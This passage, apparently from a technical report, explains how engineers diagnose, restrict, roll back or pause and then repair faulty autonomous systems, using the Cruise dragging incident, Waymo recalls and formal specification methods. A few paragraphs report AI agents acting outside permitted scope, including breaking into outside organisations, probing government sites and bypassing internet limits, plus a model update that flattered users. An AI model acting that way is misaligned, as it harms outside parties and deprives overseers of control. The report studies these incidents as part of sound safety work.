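With a good enough record, engineers can diagnose an incident by experiment. They feed the recorded inputs to the same version of the software and check that it repeats its original behaviour. If it does not, the record is missing something, perhaps the timing of messages between components. Once the replay works, they change only one factor and see whether the outcome changes. If the warehouse robot stops in time without the software delay, the collision depended on the delay.

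The experiment has limits. A recorded pedestrian cannot react to a car that now brakes earlier, so engineers have to simulate her from then on, and the result depends on how accurate the simulation is. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so investigators have to run the original and altered cases many times and compare how often the failure occurs. The experiment can also miss both causes when there are two faults. If the robot had both a delay and a wet floor, it might still collide after either one was removed.

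Engineers can also compare an event with the failures they foresaw during design. In *Safety + AI*, Gheraibia, Kabir and colleagues (2019) propose a program that detects abnormal operating data and checks whether the system's fault tree, a diagram of how smaller failures combine into a large one, explains the data. If it doesn't, the program can recommend repairing the tree. They demonstrated this only on a hypothetical aircraft fuel system.

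### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi braked late, hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it set off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She was trapped underneath, which made a wheel slip, and the robotaxi stopped when its software detected the slip. She survived with severe injuries.

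Cruise (2024) published a redacted root cause analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy, in a filing to California's utilities commission. The software had lost accurate track of the woman and misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. It therefore tried to pull over to the outermost lane, whereas a correct classification would have led to an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the software did not treat the car's position as a place to stop.

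Changing one factor at a time gives five candidate repairs:

| Location of the fault | What happened | Change to test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The software did not consider that the Nissan might hit the woman | Brake when the Nissan hits her | A milder first impact, or none |
| Perception | The software registered a side collision | Locate her correctly | Emergency stop, no dragging |
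| Assumption | The map had the wrong lane edge | Correct the map | The car probably stays where it is |
| Rule | The car pulled over after a side collision | Stay still after any collision that may involve a person | No dragging |
| Human support | The car moved before remote staff could assess the scene | Wait for their approval | No dragging, if they see her |

Exponent also ruled out one plausible cause, the software's failure to consistently classify the woman as a pedestrian before the impact. This did not affect what the car did afterwards, because the car treated everything other than a vehicle in the same way as a pedestrian.

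Experts disagree about the first row. She landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before contact, and Exponent calculated that the car had to start braking by then to avoid her. It concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, replies that the car could physically have stopped in time and had clear warnings. Its camera captured the Nissan hitting her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, about two seconds before the last chance to brake. Both use the same log, but Exponent judges the car by human reaction times and Koopman by what its sensors made possible. Koopman's standard is more useful for repair, since a revision can improve the car even where a human driver would have failed.

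Either correcting the perception or changing the rule would have prevented the dragging, but the two revisions would have different effects on later incidents. If Cruise had corrected only the perception, a later car that hit someone with its side and trapped them underneath could classify the collision correctly, follow the same rule and drag them. A new rule to stay still would protect that person, even if the software again misclassified the collision. But cars would then stay stopped in traffic after minor scrapes, which has its own dangers. Correcting the map would have helped on this street but would not help a car in an inner lane.

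Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) describes a recall of 950 vehicles, for which the remedy was "an update to the Collision Detection Subsystem". That subsystem both identified the type of collision and selected the response. The report does not disclose whether the update changed how the car identified collisions, how it selected a response, or both, and Cruise marked the field for the cause of the defect "not reported". Cruise stated that a car with the update would have stayed still on 2 October, but either change would have had that result.

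Cruise also had to estimate how often the fault could cause harm, so it spent about three weeks searching past driving data and simulating similar collisions. It concluded in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. The range was wide because the estimate depended heavily on simulations, as Cruise's cars had driven only a little over five million miles in total.

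### Looking beyond a root cause

Exponent called the misread side collision the "root cause" and the map error a contributing factor. The table has several changes that would have prevented the dragging, although the label "root cause" suggests that one fault matters most. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has long argued that people searching for a root cause tend to stop too early, often at a broken part or a person who made a mistake. Accidents can also happen when every part works as designed. Gheraibia and colleagues cite two of her examples, the failed first launch of the Ariane 5 rocket and the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The Cruise collision fits this description, since Exponent found no hardware or software failure.

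Leveson's method, Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), treats an accident as a failure of control. Her 2019 handbook divides the work into five parts. Analysts collect the facts and define the hazard. They map the people, organisations and machines that were supposed to control it, and the instructions and feedback that pass between them. For each of these, they ask what it was responsible for, what information it had and why its action made sense at the time. They then look for weaknesses that affect the whole system, such as poor communication or commercial pressure. Finally, they recommend changes and a way to check that they work.

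For Cruise, the map would include the car, the remote assistance staff in Arizona, the engineers and managers in San Francisco, and the regulators. The staff in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already moving. An analyst would ask why Cruise had designed the car to move without their confirmation, a question that would not come up in a search for a faulty component. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that waiting for that confirmation could have avoided the dragging altogether. One possible reason, though this is speculation, is that San Francisco officials had complained for months about robotaxis that blocked traffic and emergency vehicles.

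CAST also covers how the record of the incident was handled, a process that a software update to the car would not have sped up. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved. The 14-second clip that managers first saw ended before the dragging, and at 12:53 a.m. Cruise issued a press release that did not mention it. A full video from nine cameras was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system notified staff only at 6:28, after the rest of the car's data had uploaded. An engineer had already worked out what happened and told colleagues at 3:45.

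The method needs interviews and documents that a company may not want to share, relies heavily on the analyst's judgement, and can produce a long list of recommendations with no measure of which would prevent the most harm. Replay is better for testing a specific change to the software, but it cannot show why the company chose the old rule, or why its managers spent the night discussing a clip that left out the worst of the accident.

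## Restricting, rolling back or pausing a system before the repair

After an incident, operators often start by limiting where, when or whether the system runs, because few can leave a faulty system running for as long as a diagnosis can take. Exponent's diagnosis of the Cruise collision came out the year after the crash. To set a limit, an operator only needs to know the conditions in which the failure occurs. A warehouse owner, for example, can keep robots out of wet aisles before anyone knows why they slid.

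A limit is also quicker to test than a repair. New braking software could change a robot's behaviour on every trip, so engineers have to rerun ordinary trips as well as the collision. If the limit is just to avoid one aisle, engineers need to confirm that the robots stay out of it and that the other aisles can take the extra traffic.

A partial restriction imposed early can prevent more incidents than a full pause imposed late. Suppose a fault causes two incidents a week and the repair takes six weeks. An operator that does nothing can expect 12 incidents. If, after one day, it restricts the system so that it meets the situation in which it can fail 90% less often, it can expect about 1.5. If it deliberates for two weeks and then pauses the system completely, it can expect four.

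Operators have three main interim measures:

| Measure | Speed | Lost service | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower operating domain | Hours, if the operator can predict where or when the hazard occurs | Trips in the excluded places or conditions; some others take longer | The hazard turns up outside the excluded area; the replacement routes have dangers of their own |
| Return to an earlier version | Hours to days once engineers know which version is at fault | Little after installation, apart from newer features | Faults that the newer version had repaired come back |
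| Full pause | Almost at once for new trips or tasks | All of it | Vehicles stop in bad places; agents leave work half done |

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo restricted its cars the same day, according to the report it submitted to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The company used weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. The restrictions covered all 3,791 affected vehicles.

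Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. The company was still developing the final remedy when it filed its report in early May. In its letter *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA accepted the recall but required an amended report describing the remedy.

Waymo acted much faster here than it had with school buses, where it set no restriction before the hotfix. To restrict the system, it only needed to know that deep water on a fast road was dangerous and roughly where to expect it, not why the software slowed the vehicle instead of stopping it.

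But the restriction left the faulty response in place, so a car could still slow down and drive into floodwater if a road flooded without warning. In May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Perhaps the weather controls had missed some floods, or perhaps these were slower streets and the original restriction, which covered only faster roads, was too narrow. Either way, Waymo had to replace a selective limit with a much broader one.

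### Freeway construction zones

Waymo also restricted its cars on freeways, where it lifted the limits and then had to bring them back. The main events of 2026 were:

| Date | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars pass ramp closure signs and enter planned construction zones in Phoenix | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has put operational mitigations in place |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | The next day, Waymo restricts freeway driving again, until it has found and addressed the root causes |
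| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board reviews the events | It decides on recall 26E035, covering 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software | Freeway driving begins to resume on 25 June |
| 29 July | Public freeway rides return in Phoenix | Other cities follow |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes | Waymo narrows the operating domain on 6 November |
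| 9 November | Three more | On 11 November California bans Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspends freeway rides everywhere |
| 19 November | | Waymo files a new recall with no finished remedy |

Waymo tied the April restriction to a fairly modest condition. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the mitigations as "improved awareness and response to freeway closures". These mitigations suit the Phoenix events, since an operator can find out about planned closures in advance. In the Bay Area, however, the cars entered closed lanes from an adjacent open lane. Waymo attributed this to the software putting too much priority on avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. Better information about closures might have kept some of those cars away, but it would not have corrected the priority the software gave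 to other hazards.

Waymo was responding to near misses, which is when an interim measure can do the most good. These near misses would not have shown up in crash statistics. *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* reports that federal data at the time of the recall listed only four incidents involving Waymo cars on or near Phoenix freeways, none of them in a construction zone.

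The June software changed more than the April mitigations had. It improved how the cars recognised construction zones and gave those zones a more appropriate priority over other hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might already be in one. Elliot Slade told CBS News that his robotaxi had instead sped up among construction signs and police lights in May. Waymo also gave its remote assistance staff more ability to help a car that had entered a zone. Slowing down and remote help reduce the harm when the software fails to keep a car out.

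Accounts differ on when freeway service resumed because Waymo's cars returned to freeways before public riders did. Waymo told NHTSA that freeway operations began to resume on 25 June, four days before the last vehicle received the update. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported that public freeway rides restarted in Phoenix on 29 July, ten weeks after the May restriction. A spokesperson said the Bay Area and Los Angeles would follow within days, according to SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026). Waymo probably spent the weeks in between driving the updated cars on freeways without public riders.

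### The return of the freeway restriction

On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo then changed its operating domain to reduce its cars' exposure to freeway closures. Three days later, three more cars drove through coned-off sections, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the 11 closed-lane incidents since 1 October.

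The failure on 9 November happened even though Waymo had designed the restriction for exactly this hazard. To avoid closures while still using freeways, the company has to know where the closures are, but road crews can close a lane at short notice or somewhere other than planned. A ban on all freeway driving removes far more service, but it is much easier to get right because it does not depend on that information.

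California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) imposed that ban on 11 November. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's vehicles had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Waymo suspended freeway rides the same day in all five of its freeway markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority.

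Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). That description is hard to reconcile with 24 entries into closed freeway sections in seven months, 13 before the June software and 11 after it. The counts do not show whether the software helped, because Waymo expanded its California service area in August and its cars may have encountered far more closures in the autumn than in the spring. The software may have made each encounter safer and still left too many entries for the DMV to accept.

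It is also unclear whether the November incidents had the same cause as the earlier ones. The June software improved the car's response to emergency vehicles only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. The police on Interstate 280 were holding back traffic on an open road, so the improvement may not have applied.

By late November Waymo was still working on a remedy for closed lanes, according to The Straits Times, and had given no date for the return of freeway rides. The DMV will lift its ban only after Waymo has demonstrated effective corrective action. In the meantime, Waymo has continued to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. This is a useful compromise, because keeping the cars off freeways entirely would produce no evidence about how they behave there, and a clean record during that time would not show that the fault had been fixed.

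Waymo's freeway pause mainly affects people making longer journeys. The cars still run on surface streets, but Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that losing freeways could change routes, ride lengths and how the cost compares with Uber or Lyft. Diverted cars also spend more time around pedestrians, cyclists and junctions, so the pause removes one danger but adds some exposure to others. Waymo has not published figures showing the net effect.

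### A hazard that is hard to map

Waymo filed a second recall on 19 November, for intersections where people direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that both recalls cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. The hand-signal recall followed a crash on 8 May. A Waymo car had stopped at an officer's signal. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved off and collided with another vehicle.

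According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, Waymo began installing an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November. The first car was updated four months after the crash. The public accounts mention no restrictions on the service during those months, and it is hard to see which restriction would have worked. Waymo could have avoided some planned events where police direct traffic, but officers may also direct traffic at almost any intersection after a crash or a power cut, so Waymo would have had to stop the service to remove the hazard completely.

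Whether a narrower domain works therefore depends largely on how well the operator can predict the hazard. School buses run at known hours, and freeways are easy to identify on a map. Floods can be partly predicted from the weather. An officer's hand signal may come without warning, so when a fault involves a hazard like this, the operator has to choose between a quick repair, a pause and accepting the risk.

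### Returning to an earlier version

If an update introduced the fault, the operator can restore the previous version, as OpenAI did after a GPT-4o update made the model flatter users. That version has already run in service, so engineers know much more about it than about a new repair.

Airlines rolled back flight-control software on a very large scale in November 2025. On 30 October, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark had briefly pitched down without a command from its pilots, injuring several people. Airbus announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The vulnerable computer turns commands from the pilots or autopilot into movements of the elevators and ailerons, which pitch and roll the aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued an emergency directive the same day, and for most aircraft the remedy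 was to restore the computer's previous software version.

About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. The rollback took roughly two to three hours on most of them, though some older ones needed new hardware. Airlines cancelled or delayed flights over a busy weekend, but by 1 December Airbus counted fewer than 100 aircraft that still needed the work. The fleet had kept flying during the four-week investigation before the rollback, because nobody can choose a rollback until they know that the software version contributed to the problem, although they can restrict the operating domain with less knowledge.

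Returning to an older version also brings back its faults. Engineers usually put many changes into one release, so removing it also removes repairs unrelated to the incident. Suppose version 8 of the warehouse software fixed a fault that made robots drop heavy bins, but also introduced the braking delay. If the owner returns to version 7, the robots brake on time but start dropping heavy bins again. A sensible operator would check what else version 8 repaired and add temporary limits where needed, such as a ban on heavy bins.

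Waymo would have faced this choice with its school bus fault. Returning to the software from before August 2025 could have removed the fault that led to its later recall, but probably not the older causes of its violations. It would also have undone any other improvements in the August release.

Sometimes there is no good version to return to. Waymo's flood recall covers driving systems produced from March 2022 onwards, which suggests that a recent update did not introduce the weakness. An old version may also be incompatible with newer maps or hardware, or contain security holes that engineers have since closed. Rolling back a software agent does not undo its past actions, so someone still has to restore the files it deleted or cancel the orders it placed.

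### Pausing completely

Pausing a system takes less diagnosis than restricting it or rolling it back, but the operator has to decide how it should stop. Robotaxis that halt where they are can block the road. SFist reports that disabled Waymo cars were probably at least partly to blame for heavy congestion in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. For a robotaxi company, a safe pause usually means refusing new trips, finishing current ones where possible and returning the cars to a depot. An agent that moves money or edits a database also needs a safe point at which to stop, or it may leave a task half finished.

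In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after their agents acted outside their permitted scope. Most of these incidents happened in training or evaluation, so the companies applied limits mainly there.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's account of preparing GPT-6 Astra for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

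Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. This was closer to narrowing the operating domain than to a full pause, since it targeted the settings in which an agent was most likely to cause harm.

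OpenAI imposed a broader pause in September, after stopping a training run in which an agent had reached an outside chatbot it was not supposed to use. It said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. If the pause was a response to several incidents, the repair may require more than one correction, because a series of incidents suggests that the company's controls are weak more generally.

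OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. This condition is weaker than the one Waymo faces in California, because Waymo has to convince the DMV, while OpenAI set its own standard and decides when it has met it. In June, Waymo similarly made its own judgment that its software was ready for freeways.

A pause this broad can also slow the repair. Engineers have to run the system to replay an incident, and they test a new safeguard by giving an agent the chance to get past it. A company that stops all evaluation of its most capable models has to either exempt this work and do it in a more tightly closed environment, or rely on weaker models that may behave differently.

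## Repairing explicit rules and formal specifications

Interim measures limit the harm but leave the faulty behaviour in place, so engineers still have to revise the specification. When explicit rules produce the behaviour, engineers can write them in a formal logic, and a program can then check whether a proposed revision is workable before any robot runs it.

Engineers usually write formal specifications in temporal logic, which adds words about time to the "and", "or" and "if ... then" of ordinary logic. "Always" means at every step from now on, "next" means at the following step, and "eventually" means now or at some later step. For example, a rule might be "always, if a person is within one metre, the robot is stationary at the next step". A program can check this rule against a log one step at a time.

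### A delivery robot and a locked door

A hypothetical hospital robot carries medicine from its base along a corridor and through a door to a ward. Staff sometimes close the door, and the robot cannot open it. The engineers cannot guarantee deliveries if the door might stay closed forever, so they write an assumption, A, that whenever the door is closed, it eventually reopens. They also write a guarantee, G, that whenever a nurse requests medicine, the robot eventually delivers it. The specification is "if A, then G", which engineers call the assume-guarantee form.

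One night somebody locks the door. The robot stops in front of it until morning, blocking a fire exit, and the ward gets no medicine. The robot has still met its specification, because the specification is an "if ... then" statement, which is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false. The locked door makes the first half, A, false, so the statement would be true whatever the robot did, including driving in circles all night.

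In this simple form, a false assumption cancels every guarantee that depends on it, including those unrelated to the door. If the engineers had listed "keep fire exits clear" alongside delivery, that guarantee would have lapsed too. They can prevent this by requiring clear exits unconditionally.

A controller (the program that picks the robot's actions) could even satisfy the specification by making the assumption A false, for example by parking the robot against the door so that nobody can open it. *INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) mentions cooperative synthesis, which builds controllers that do not try to break their own assumptions.

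No finite log can strictly disprove the assumption that a closed door will eventually reopen, because the door might open after the log ends. *Learning policies for specification updates at runtime* (Benjamin, 2020) leaves assumptions of this kind out of its repair method, partly because violations are hard to detect while the system runs. Engineers can avoid this problem by adding a deadline. If the assumption is that a closed door reopens within ten minutes, a log that shows the door closed for longer disproves it.

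### Whether any controller can succeed

The engineers might delete A, since it was false. They would then have to check whether the remaining specification is realizable, meaning that some controller can satisfy it whatever happens around the robot. A program checks this by treating everything outside the robot's control as an opponent in a game. At each step the opponent sets the door open or closed, and then the robot moves.

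The program works backwards from the states in which the robot has reached the ward, adding any state from which the robot can be sure of reaching one already in the set. It adds the state where the robot is at an open door, because the robot can drive through. It leaves out the state where the robot is at a closed door, because the opponent can keep the door closed, and the base, because the opponent can close the door before the robot arrives. The robot starts at the base, which is not in the final set, so no controller can guarantee delivery.

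The opponent's winning plan is called a counterstrategy. Here, it is to close the door before the robot arrives and keep it closed. Engineers can use the counterstrategy to see what a repair must handle.

Suppose the engineers weaken the guarantee to "deliver or return to base". A controller that satisfies it now exists, because a robot at a closed door can return to base. But the new guarantee is too weak, because the robot could also meet it by turning back from every closed door without waiting. The engineers can instead require the robot to deliver if the door opens within ten minutes and to return otherwise.

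| Revision | Realizable? | Behaviour at the locked door |
|---|---|---|
| Keep "closed doors eventually reopen" | Yes | Anything, because the assumption is false |
| Delete the assumption | No | No controller can guarantee delivery |
| Delete it and require "deliver or return to base" | Yes | The robot returns, perhaps at once |
| Delete it and require delivery if the door opens within ten minutes, otherwise return | Yes, if the corridor stays clear | The robot waits ten minutes, then returns |
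| Delete it and give the robot a second route | Yes, if that route stays open | The robot goes round |

A realizable specification can still be bad, as the first and third rows show. The realizability check establishes only that some controller could satisfy the specification, which may describe the building incorrectly or lead to behaviour nobody wants.

Computing time is another constraint. Benjamin notes that building a controller from unrestricted temporal logic takes doubly exponential time, so researchers mostly use GR(1), a restricted form that keeps the assume-guarantee structure. GR(1) methods take time polynomial in the number of states, but each yes-or-no fact about the world can double that number.

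### Working back from a bad outcome

*Combining Abductive Reasoning and Inductive Learning to Evolve Requirements Specifications* (D'Avila Garcez, Russo and colleagues, 2002) divides a repair into diagnosis and revision. Its program takes a set of rules for how the system changes from one state to the next, and a property that should always hold. It diagnoses by abduction, reasoning back from an outcome to conditions that would explain it. The program looks for a state and an event that would break the property under the current rules. If there are none, the rules need no revision.

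One example is a light bulb wired in series with two switches, so it should be on only when both switches are on. Under the faulty rules, flicking either switch turns the bulb on. The program works back from "the bulb is on and switch A is off" and finds a counterexample in which both switches are off, someone flicks B and the bulb comes on.

The revision uses inductive learning, which derives general rules from examples, so the program needs an example of what should have happened. To make one, it keeps the starting state and the event, and arbitrarily picks a new resulting state that satisfies the property. The bulb and the two switches have eight possible combined states, and five of them satisfy the property. A real circuit would produce only one of those five, in which B is on, A is still off and the bulb is dark. In another, B is still off after someone has flicked it. Engineers can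 exclude wrong states by writing down more properties, such as "flicking one switch does not move the other", but only if they think of them.

A neural network then starts with the old rules encoded in its weights and trains on the corrected examples, which produces a revised description. D'Avila Garcez and colleagues tried the method on a specification for a car's cruise control and describe the result as early validation. *Learning to Adapt Requirements Specifications of Evolving Systems* (Borges, D'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2011) describes a later framework that uses model checking to verify properties and is meant to handle errors in the specification better.

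For the hospital robot, abduction could connect the blocked exit to a door that stays closed. But returning to base, taking another route and calling a porter would all clear the exit, and the diagnosis gives no reason to prefer one of them.

### Learning a new model from the log

Sometimes the rules are acceptable but the robot plans with an outdated model of its surroundings. *Learning Revised Models For Planning In Adaptive Systems* (Sykes, Corapi and colleagues, 2013) corrects the model using execution traces, step-by-step logs of what the robot did and what followed.

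A learning program first searches the traces for rules that explain when each action succeeds. Because the same action can work on one trip and fail on the next, the program attaches probabilities to the rules and adjusts those probabilities until the rules predict the traces as closely as possible. A planner then uses the revised model to choose a new route.

In one factory example, a robot carries an object past either location 3 or location 4 and puts it down at location 5. Going past location 3 can smash the object. Under the learned rules, putting the object down has a 10% chance of success if the robot moved to location 3 two steps earlier and a 90% chance otherwise, so the new plan goes past location 4. An investigator who looked only at the failed step might have blamed the gripper instead of the route.

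Sykes and colleagues report that the method reduced the overall failure rate in robot navigation from 30% to 10%, and people can read the learned rules. But the program cannot learn from conditions missing from the traces. If the hospital locks its door only at weekends and the traces do not record the day, the robot might learn that the door opens five times in seven, and it would still set off every Saturday.

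A robot can also rewrite the descriptions of its own actions. In *Adaptive Cognitive Agents*, Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues give a patrolling agent a description of each action's required conditions and expected result. The agent records the result of every attempt in a fixed-length log. Once the log contains a set number of failures for an action, the agent replaces that action's description.

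Suppose the log holds five attempts to move from point 0 to point 1. The first succeeded, the next two took the robot to point 3, and on the last two an obstacle sent it back to point 0. The algorithm excludes the success and weights the failures 1, 2, 3 and 4, from oldest to newest. "Ends at point 3" scores 1 + 2 = 3 and "stays at point 0" scores 3 + 4 = 7, so the algorithm now describes the action as having no effect. A planner then looks for other actions that reach point 1.

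Stringer and colleagues tested this method with five points and a fault that took the robot to point 2 instead of point 1. They varied the chance that each additional route between points was available, and ran the test ten times at each setting. The agent repaired its plan in three runs at 10%, nine at 50%, and all ten from 80% upwards. The method therefore depends heavily on having alternative routes. One successful repair at 10% lengthened the patrol from four moves to six.

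Because the algorithm scores only failures, it can describe an action that still works occasionally as one that never works. The probabilities in Sykes and colleagues' method would preserve the fact that the action sometimes works. Stringer and colleagues also assume that the agent's perception is accurate. If a dirty sensor reports an open door as closed, the agent will rewrite a correct description and take an unnecessary detour on its patrol.

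### Adding a new ability

If none of a robot's existing routes or actions can complete its task, a program can work out what new ability the robot would need. In one example, a robot must go from an assembly area to a loading area without entering a region that contains an obstacle. Its only skill takes it through an aisle. Its specification assumes that the obstacle in a parallel walkway never moves, but the obstacle then moves into the aisle.

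With an earlier method, a user would have had to add the assumption that the obstacle keeps leaving the aisle, and the robot would have waited. The same kind of assumption left the hospital robot outside a locked door. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (Meng and Kress-Gazit, 2024) presents a method that instead loosens the false assumption just enough to allow what the robot observed. If the resulting specification is unrealizable, the program searches for a new skill that makes it realizable, in this case going through the walkway. The paper demonstrates the method on a Hello Robot Stretch, a mobile robot with an arm, in a factory-like setting.

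The search becomes very slow as the number of facts grows, so Meng and colleagues used a language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, to propose the skills and a conventional program to check each proposal for realizability. In one of their tests, a robot is carrying a full cup that unexpectedly becomes empty. Empty cups may not enter the region ahead, so the robot needs a skill for turning back. If a proposal fails the check, the program analyses the counterstrategy and gives the model a plain-language description of the problem, for example that a skill would drive the robot into a traffic cone. The model has up to five rounds to produce a proposal that passes.

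The researchers compared the methods on 12 assumption violations in four simulated workspaces. In the smallest workspace, with 37 variables, the older search took 144 seconds on average and the new method took 92. In the others, with 64 to 79 variables, the older search never finished within its limit of 3,000 seconds. When they let it run longer on one problem, it ran out of memory after more than five hours.

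The new method succeeded in 35 of 36 runs, and in 26 without the feedback. It did worst, with 20 successes, when the researchers left out the step that translates the formal description of the robot and its surroundings into ordinary language. The model dates from September 2024, so a current one might need less help.

The realizability check protects against a language model's logical mistakes by rejecting any proposal that would not complete the task in the formal specification. Someone still has to build each new skill, and the check does not show that the robot can physically perform it. For example, a skill called "go through the walkway" may pass even if the walkway is too narrow. Rules that software agents write in ordinary language usually undergo no comparable check.

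### Measuring how well a rule held

Signal temporal logic extends the same ideas to measurements such as distance and speed, and adds time limits. It also measures the margin by which the robot satisfied or violated each rule.

Suppose a hospital robot must always stay at least 2.0 m from people in the lobby. It passes a visitor quickly, and the visitor steps back and falls. For an "always" rule, the margin is the worst value over the whole trip. The smallest gap in the log is 2.2 m, so the margin is 2.2 − 2.0 = +0.2 m. The robot followed the rule and the incident still occurred, so either the rule is inadequate or the cause lies elsewhere.

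If the engineers raise the limit to 3.0 m, the margin becomes 2.2 − 3.0 = −0.8, so the new rule would have forbidden the trip. But it would also forbid many trips that bothered nobody. With invented counts for 1,000 ordinary trips, the options might look like this:

| Required gap at every moment | Margin in the incident | Ordinary trips that break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | +0.2 | 0 |
| 2.21 m | −0.01 | 25 |
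| 3.0 m | −0.8 | 150 |
| 1.0 m, plus 1.0 m for each metre per second of speed | −0.8 | 10 |

The last row assumes that the robot passed the visitor at 2 m/s, which requires a gap of 3.0 m. At 1 m/s the required gap is only 2.0 m, so a robot that leaves 2.4 m complies with a margin of 0.4 m.

Engineers can have a program choose the limit from data, which is called specification mining. Meng and Kress-Gazit cite Jones and colleagues, who learned signal temporal logic specifications from data and used them to detect anomalies. A program that can change only the fixed distance, and must make the incident a violation while failing as few ordinary trips as possible, will choose a value barely above 2.2 m. That limit fits the one recorded fall so closely that a robot could pass the next visitor just as fast at 2.3 m and still comply.

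The speed-based rule looks best in the table, but one incident cannot show that speed was the cause. The robot may have approached from behind, or the visitor may have already been unsteady. Engineers need more incidents, or experiments at different speeds, before they can justify choosing that rule over the others.

### Changing the order of the rules

Sometimes each rule is sensible but the rules are ranked in the wrong order. In a strictly ranked rulebook of the kind Censi and colleagues describe, the system chooses between two actions using the highest-ranked rule on which their violation scores differ.

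Perhaps the hospital robot stayed at the locked door because visitors were standing nearby, and it could leave only by passing one of them at a distance of 1.5 m. Its rules, in order of priority, were to avoid contact, keep a 2.0 m gap, keep exits clear and deliver on time. Staying broke the rule about exits, but leaving would have broken the higher-ranked rule about the gap. If the engineers swap these two rules, the robot will leave in the same situation.

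The swap changes the robot's choice only when two actions score equally on avoiding contact and one is better for the gap while the other is better for exits. A swap can therefore be a narrow revision, but how narrow depends on how often the two rules conflict, which could be every hour in a crowded hospital. Waymo's change to its school bus priorities was the same kind of repair.

Censi and colleagues also allow engineers to leave two rules unranked. If an incident reveals a conflict between such rules, the engineers can add the missing ranking. This is safer than swapping the ranks of two rules, because it preserves every existing preference and settles only choices that the rulebook had left open.

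Engineers can still infer little about the full ranking of the rules from one incident. Four rules have 24 possible strict rankings. If the engineers conclude that the rule about clear exits should outrank the rule about the gap, 12 rankings remain, including some that put delivering on time before avoiding contact. People have to rule those out using what they already know.

### Why one incident fits many revisions

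Benjamin's experiments show how a program can find a revision that passes every formal check but is still wrong. He made four faulty versions of a specification for an automated forklift, each with one wrong assumption. For each version, he wrote a short trace that violated only that assumption.

His method combines two programs. One searches for edits to the assumptions, such as adding or deleting a condition, that make them consistent with the trace. The other uses reinforcement learning to set the limits of that search, such as how many edits to allow. This second program receives a higher reward for a realizable result and an additional reward for weak assumptions, which allow a wider range of events. After up to about ten hours of training, the method usually found a realizable revision in one or two attempts.

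One faulty version of the specification assumed that a forklift that drops its load while far away will still be far away at the next step. The assumption should have been about a forklift that stays idle. At one point in the trace, the forklift dropped its load while far away and was nearby at the next step. The program kept "drops" and changed the result, so the specification then assumed that dropping a load far away brings the forklift nearby.

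This revision fits the trace and is realizable, but it is false. Replacing "drops" with "stays idle" would have fitted the trace just as well. Several other revisions in the experiments were also wrong. Benjamin planned to test each revision against further traces but had not yet built that step, and he also recommends longer traces. Additional or longer traces would have given the program more chances to reject the false assumption, because a forklift that drops a load far away and stays there would contradict it.

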